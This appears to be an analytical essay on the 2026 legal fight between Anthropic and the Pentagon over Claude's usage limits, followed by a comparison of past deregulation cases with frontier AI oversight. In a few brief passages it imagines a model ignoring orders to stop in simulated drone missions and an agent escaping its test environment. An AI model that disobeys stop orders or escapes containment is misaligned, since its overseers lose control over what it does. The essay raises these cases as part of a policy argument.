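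That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

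Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

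On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, these threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

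Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. More than an hour before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

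Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to one of the designations go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the other designation and both February orders. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, citing an "active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

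### Two rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and one designation | The other designation |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
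| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked both orders | Upheld the designation |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Lin concluded that this covers secret attacks, not contract terms that a company defends in public. The government had also dropped its main factual claim, made in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By August, neither side disputed that the company can't access or change a model once the military has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than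 any other "black box" model.

She found direct evidence of retaliation in the officials' own words. Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

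The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, as quoted in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under this law. They accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

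The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress was targeting threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

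Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Other federal agencies can still buy Claude.

The accounts of why officials acted are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute. He may have had two motives, or the evidence of retaliation may have been stronger for the sweeping orders that only Judge Lin reviewed. But at least one court has probably misjudged the main reason for the designations.

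Henderson's concern about the breadth of the ruling is reasonable. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If such training counts as manipulation, a developer's main protection is the Secretary's judgement about which refusals threaten national security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

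Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic’s case, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and no decision on the request has been reported.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument has three premises:

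- Elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law.
- Soldiers need tools that work when they expect them to.
- A supplier that builds its own limits into a tool can make it fail at a critical moment, whatever its motives.

The first premise is strong because few people would want a software company to decide which military operations go ahead. Michael said that Anthropic had once suggested the Pentagon phone it for permission to make exceptions to its limits. But Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose doesn't stop the military from buying a different product. If Congress, which is also elected, set rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, suppliers would have less reason to set their own.

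The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, points out in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the third premise doesn't require bad intent. The main evidence for the premise is that Claude has refused government users' requests before. In the incident the government cited most in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

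The military uses a special version and tests each new model before installing it. Testing can miss a hidden restriction, so the Pentagon's concern has some basis. But the same risk exists with every developer's models, and a company that has publicly announced its limits seems unlikely to hide them.

The argument against the Pentagon is about what other developers will learn from the dispute:

- Developers often know more than their customers about when a model is likely to fail.
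- Stating limits openly lets a customer plan around them or choose another supplier.
- If an open limit brings a penalty much larger than the lost contract, developers will avoid setting limits, or will hide them.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion penalty would be at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. A company could sensibly give up $100 million to keep a limit it believed in, but a $2 billion loss would be much harder to explain to investors.

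Four technology trade associations and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment, but this doesn't show that any company changed its safeguards. Anthropic kept both limits and later made a record share offering, although Judge Lin's injunction had protected it from most of the damage.

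### Three imagined cases

If the Pentagon lets a developer's contract expire because the developer won't allow its model to choose targets, and then hires a competitor, that is ordinary purchasing. The Pentagon gets a tool without the restriction, and the developer loses only that customer. Judge Lin wrote that the department may choose its own AI supplier. The case would be different if the developer had accepted every term and lost the contract only because its chief executive had criticised the president. When she asked about a case like that, the government's lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

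If the Pentagon forbade all its contractors to do any business with the developer, an aircraft manufacturer would have to stop using the model even to answer questions about staff holidays, which has nothing to do with whether weapons work. The argument about reliability can't justify such a ban, but the ban would harm the developer far more and be a much stronger warning to others. Hegseth announced a ban of this kind in February, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the Pentagon never withdrew the announcement, which made no such exception.

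A narrower ban, covering only contractors' work for the Pentagon, is harder to judge. The Pentagon has a fair interest in knowing what is inside the systems it buys through other companies. It could mostly protect that interest by writing the requirement into each contract, without declaring the developer a national security risk.

In the third case, a developer plans to publish tests showing that its model sometimes ignores orders to stop in simulated drone missions. An official calls to say that publishing them would make future government approvals difficult. Here the Pentagon's argument supports the developer, because a military that needs reliable tools needs to know about this failure.

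The law is also fairly clear that officials can't use threats to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the group. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring distributors to drop books it found objectionable.

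But informal threats are hard to prove. Anthropic could show what officials were thinking because the officials posted their reasons on social media. A phone call may leave no record, and a developer that depends on government approvals may prefer to delay its report and say nothing. The threat in the third case would be easier for the government to use than a blacklist and might damage safety more, because outsiders would never learn about the finding.

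### What rival developers agreed to

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called "safety theater" in an internal memo.

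A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause without exceptions gives up the right to forbid lawful uses by contract. Signing doesn't show that the supplier weakened its safeguards, because it may never have had contractual limits on lawful uses, and it can still train its models to refuse some requests. Neither court ruling is known to have found that a rival weakened its safeguards, but this is weak evidence that rivals kept them, because the judges were deciding Anthropic's case.

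Anthropic made the clearest documented concession when it agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. It did so through ordinary bargaining with a large customer, before any official had threatened it. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its broader promise to pause development, but Judge Lin's account does not link the two events.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing each developer's military usage terms before and after January 2026, and by running the same tests on its military and commercial models. Outsiders can't test the military models without the Pentagon's cooperation.

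## What past deregulation shows, and whether it applies to AI

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI developers weakened their safeguards in 2026, so people who worry about lighter oversight often argue from industries with longer records. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Loosening rules led to disasters in other industries.
- Frontier AI resembles those industries in the ways that mattered.
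- So loosening the oversight of frontier AI risks a disaster.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, make a similar argument against deregulating AI. They point to thalidomide and aviation, where the risk of a fatal crash on each departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit this mostly to stricter rules, although aircraft and engines also improved. But in both examples, governments added safety rules. Judging the effects of deregulation requires cases in which governments removed rules, and the outcomes of those cases varied widely.

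### Airlines after 1978

When Congress freed American airlines to set their own fares and routes, many people expected more crashes. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, describe cover stories about crashes and near misses that three national magazines ran in 1987. The popular theory was that competition had forced airlines to spend less on safety.

Flying became safer after airline deregulation. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after it. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

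Flying had been getting safer for decades before deregulation, so the later fall in accident rates doesn't show that deregulation helped. Rose projected the 1955–77 trend and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, so deregulation apparently neither sped up nor slowed the improvement. The rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, when it should have risen if airlines had been neglecting their aircraft.

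The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to ground aircraft and tightened some safety rules. In 1978 it raised its requirements for pilots, training and maintenance at commuter airlines, the small carriers that took over many routes from the large ones. The passenger fatality rate on commuter airlines then fell by more than half.

Some of the worries were reasonable. In 1979–86, passengers on 19 new jet airlines had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying per flight, about 14 times the risk on established airlines. This figure is uncertain because it rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Most studies found that new airlines were no worse than established ones on total accidents.

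Financial pressure also seems to affect safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's profits with its accidents the next year. Airlines had about 7 percent fewer accidents when their operating margin had been 7.6 percentage points higher. The link held when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it wasn't just that well-managed airlines were both more profitable and safer. It was strongest at smaller airlines and didn't clearly appear at the largest, possibly because the FAA watched those more closely.

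Customers' choices would have been a poor substitute for the FAA's safety oversight. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about a third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided one for two weeks, but bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks.

### Railways after 1980

American railways may have become safer because of deregulation. Before 1980, federal rules limited how railways could set prices and made it hard for them to close little-used lines. Several went bankrupt, and many put off repairs. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railways set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with customers.

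The railways then had more money for maintenance. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, their return on investment rose from an average of 2 percent in the 1970s to around 7 percent, and they spent $364 billion on maintenance and capital improvements between 1980 and 2002.

Train accidents fell from 10,248 in 1976 to 2,619 in 1995, according to *Rail Transportation* (1997), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Accidents per mile travelled fell by 70 percent. The rate of accidents caused by track or signal defects fell by an average of 10 percent a year until 1987, as one would expect if railways were finally repairing their track.

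It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Staggers Act. The Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors free markets, credits the act with about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013. GAO couldn't establish any direct link between changes in how railways operated and changes in safety, because the available operations data covered only the largest freight railways while the safety data covered the whole industry. Elvik's *Economic Deregulation and Transport Safety*, which combines the results of earlier studies, also finds that rail safety improved after deregulation but warns that deregulation may not have caused the improvement. The evidence that deregulation didn't make railways more dangerous is much stronger than the evidence for crediting it with any particular share of the improvement.

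Federal safety inspectors stayed on the railways throughout. In the mid-1990s there were 270 of them, plus about 130 from the states, and they could recommend fines. Their agency could also stop trains in an emergency.

But the improvement was uneven. Deaths per million train miles were only 1 percent lower in 1993 than in 1976. Of the people who died in 1995, 94 percent were trespassing on the tracks or were in collisions at road crossings. Railways had reduced accidents that wrecked their own trains much faster than they had reduced deaths among people outside the trains. This comparison is a bit unfair to the railways, since drivers and trespassers cause many of these deaths and road traffic had grown. But it fits the theory that companies deal first with the harm they pay for.

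### Savings and loans in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits from the public and lent the money to homebuyers, mostly through long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. By 1982 the industry's tangible capital, its cushion against losses, had fallen from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *History of the Eighties* (1997).

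Closing the insolvent thrifts would have been expensive, so Congress and the thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, let them try to grow out of trouble. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 lifted limits on the interest rates thrifts could pay and let them lend much more to businesses and on commercial property. The Board cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent and let thrifts use accounting methods that hid their losses. Congress had also raised federal deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account.

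Together, these changes gave thrift owners a reason to make bad bets. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $98 million. If it closes, its owners get nothing and the insurer pays $2 million. Suppose it instead stays open and puts $20 million into a property project with a 40 percent chance of doubling the money and a 60 percent chance of losing it all. On average the project loses $4 million. But if it succeeds, the owners have $18 million, so the bet is worth $7.2 million to them. If it fails, the insurer pays $22 million, so its expected cost rises from $2 million to $13.2 million. Depositors have no reason to object, because the government guarantees their money.

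Supervisors were supposed to stop such bets, but they were understaffed. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985. In the district that included Texas, where some of the worst losses occurred, the number of examinations fell from 261 to 173 in one year, after the regional office moved and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. The Bank Board was also responsible for promoting the industry it supervised.

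In 1983, closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost roughly $25 billion, but the insurance fund had about $6 billion. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut (2000), puts the eventual cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995.

Wider lending powers might have done little damage at thrifts that had enough capital and faced regular examinations. The government gave those powers to thrifts whose owners had little left to lose, just as supervision was weakening.

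### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The final report of a public inquiry led by Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, was published in September 2024 and traced the Grenfell Tower fire to decades of failure by government and the construction industry. Official fire guidance was unclear about which materials were safe on tall buildings. In 2001 a government-commissioned test showed panels like Grenfell's burning violently, but the government neither published the results nor tightened the guidance.

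In 2009 a fire at another London block, Lakanal House, killed six people. The coroner asked the government in 2013 to make the guidance clearer, but officials hadn't finished revising it when Grenfell burned. Ministers wanted departments to remove old regulations whenever they added new ones. The inquiry found that this deregulatory agenda dominated the housing department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, told the inquiry that the agenda hadn't applied to fire safety in building rules. The inquiry rejected this because his own officials and documents from the time contradicted him.

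The inquiry also blamed many others. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. These companies had manipulated tests and misled customers. The body that tested building materials, which the government had privatised in 1997, had let commercial interests compromise its work. The architects and contractors didn't check that the materials were safe, and the council's building inspectors failed to notice. The organisation that managed the tower neglected fire safety, and the London Fire Brigade had no proper plan for evacuating a tall building.

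Measured against the rules in force, the government's main failure after Lakanal House was leaving defective guidance in place when ministers had good reason to fix it. They didn't remove a ban on these panels, so "regulation forgone" is a better description than "deregulation", though the effect on the residents was the same.

### The four cases compared

| | Airlines | Railways | Savings and loans | Grenfell Tower |
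|---|---|---|---|---|
| What government loosened | Fares, routes and entry | Freight rates, contracts and line closures | Limits on lending, capital requirements and supervision | Little directly; it put off fixing fire guidance |
| Did an independent safety inspector remain? | Yes, with power to ground aircraft | Yes, with power to fine railways and stop trains | Partly; too few examiners, and a regulator that also promoted the industry | Partly; council inspectors who missed the danger |
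| How often did small failures give warning? | Constantly | Thousands of accidents a year | Often; many thrifts were insolvent for years | A few fires and a test over about 25 years |
| Who paid for harm? | Passengers, airlines and their insurers | Railways, their workers and people on or near the tracks | Mostly taxpayers | Residents |
| How rare was the worst outcome? | Fatal crashes in most years | Fatal accidents every year | A crisis once in decades | A fire this deadly once in decades |

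Loosening rules therefore does not always lead to disaster. In the cases that went well, governments stopped controlling prices but kept safety inspectors in place. Where deregulation went badly, safety checks were weak, and much of the harm fell on people who had no control over the decisions.

Four cases can't show which feature mattered most, because the features mostly occur together. Other cases help a little. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so having a lot to lose didn't make it careful enough. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found many of its problems before it failed, so spotting a danger may not be enough if supervisors act slowly. Until 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote air travel as well as regulate its safety, and its record shows that an agency with conflicting duties can sometimes still protect the public.

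### Frontier AI on the same five features

Governments never controlled the price of AI models or the number of developers, so they can't deregulate AI the way they deregulated airlines and railways. The repeal of reporting duties in January 2025, the main federal loosening so far, removed a source of safety information. That resembles the weakening of thrift supervision more than the deregulation of airfares, but the change was much smaller, and three states have since passed AI safety laws. A federal law that blocked those state laws without replacing them would be much closer to what happened with thrifts.

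The biggest weakness in frontier AI oversight is that no American inspector has the power to check safeguards or stop a release. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Even the thrifts had examiners with legal powers, although too few of them. The European Commission has similar powers, but only over models sold in the EU.

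AI looks better on warnings. The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's other incidents in 2026 prompted pauses and better monitoring, much as a near miss can lead an airline to change its procedures.

Aviation also shows that incident reports can mislead. In the 1980s the airlines in Rose's 1990 study reported about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with about three accidents. Accidents are hard to hide, but what counts as an incident is partly a matter of judgement, and a careful airline may report more of them. International flights had 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as similar domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA was less likely to find out about them. California's incident reports have the same problem. A developer with many reports might be reckless, or it might have the best monitoring. Regulators also have no count like the number of departures from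 which to calculate an incident rate.

Some AI dangers might give little warning. An agent that escapes its test environment can cause a small problem before a large one, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first problem might be a large one. Each new model can also do things that earlier ones couldn't, so a good record with old models is weaker evidence of future safety than a good record with the same type of aircraft.

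People outside the company would bear most of the harm from a serious AI accident, as they did at Grenfell. Airlines, by contrast, lose aircraft and passengers in a crash, and their insurers then charge them more. Rose cites an estimate that crashes in which the pilot was at fault raised an airline's later insurance costs by about $10 million on average, in 1990 dollars. Insurance gives AI developers less of this incentive to avoid accidents, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers don't cover a risk, they have no reason to charge careless developers more for it.

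The comparison with thrifts is weaker here because no government guarantees AI companies' debts, so investors who fund a reckless developer can lose their money. But if a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, others would bear the remaining losses, and its owners would be in a similar position to the thrift owners.

AI differs from airlines most in how rare its disasters would be. The airlines in Rose's 1990 study averaged 1.35 accidents a year each, most of them not fatal, so if deregulation had doubled the risk, the increase would soon have shown up in the figures. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year and weaker oversight doubled it, the chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from 90 percent to 82 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that weaker oversight was safe. It would also be weak evidence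 that strict rules had worked.

Frontier AI therefore resembles the cases where deregulation did harm, both in lacking a strong inspector and in who bears the harm. Like aviation, it has frequent warnings of some problems, at least of misbehaving agents. None of the four industries is a good guide to how likely an AI catastrophe is, because none built a product whose abilities changed so much from year to year.

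### Three objections

One objection is that people study disasters and ignore quiet successes, as in the airline debate. According to a count that Rose reproduces, the New York Times ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets in the year from October 1988. That was 138 stories for every 1,000 deaths, compared with 0.02 for every 1,000 cancer deaths.

A list of disasters can't show how often loosening rules leads to one. If governments loosened 200 sets of rules and four of the changes ended in disaster, a book about those four would leave out the 98 percent that didn't. Studies of transport have found changes that did no detectable harm to safety. Elvik found no statistically significant change in road safety after several countries deregulated road transport, and a review published by the International Transport Forum found no evidence that restructuring had made railways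 less safe in the countries it covered.

This is a strong objection to the general claim that deregulation causes disasters. It is weaker against the narrower claim about weak safety checks, because most of the deregulation that wasn't followed by disaster involved prices, competition or ownership. Looking only for disasters can also miss other harm. If California had stopped its random workplace inspections, injuries at those workplaces might have risen by about a tenth without any single accident big enough to prompt an inquiry. And for AI, even a 2 percent chance of the worst outcome could be too high.

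Other causes also contributed. High interest rates had wiped out much of the thrifts' capital before Congress widened their powers, and a collapse in Texas property prices made the losses worse. At Grenfell, either the manufacturers' dishonesty or the contractors' carelessness might alone have been enough to put dangerous panels on the building.

But safety oversight exists partly to catch other people's mistakes. The useful test is whether better oversight would have prevented or reduced the harm, even with the other causes in place. At Grenfell it probably would have, because a clear ban on the panels would have been much harder to get around than confusing guidance. England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats the year after the fire. Closing insolvent thrifts in 1983 would still have been expensive, but it would have stopped their owners from continuing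 to gamble with insured deposits. The test doesn't show exactly how much of the $153 billion this would have saved. The same caution applies to the successes, since better technology also made railways and airlines safer.

The hindsight objection is harder to answer. After a disaster, investigators look for warnings and usually find some, but every large organisation also receives warnings of disasters that never happen. The magazine covers of 1987 gave warnings that the accident figures didn't support.

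One way to reduce this bias is to count only warnings that were written down beforehand, named a specific danger and reached someone who could act. The coroner's letter after Lakanal House meets these criteria, as do the requests for more thrift examiners from Edwin Gray, who chaired the Bank Board from 1983. The White House budget office resisted Gray's requests. The fear about airline safety was specific enough to check, and the accident data counted against it.

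In AI, the internal safety warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed might also pass the test, but the public learned of them only after the attacks. The warnings would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how many others OpenAI's staff had given and how many of those had proved wrong. Regularly recording internal warnings before anyone knows the outcome would make this possible.

### When loosening did harm

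The four cases suggest that loosening rules, or refusing to fix them, is most dangerous under these conditions:

- The change weakens safety checks, or leaves a known gap in them, instead of freeing prices or entry.
- No inspector remains with enough staff, information and power to stop a dangerous practice.
- The people who decide to take the risk can pass most of the losses to others.
- Warnings are rare, or the people who receive them can ignore them at little cost.

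These conditions are a reasonable guide, but they come from a small number of cases and don't give a probability of disaster. They also aren't a reason to keep every rule. The railways probably became safer after the end of price controls that had left them too poor to repair their track, and an AI rule that took engineers away from useful safety work could do similar damage.
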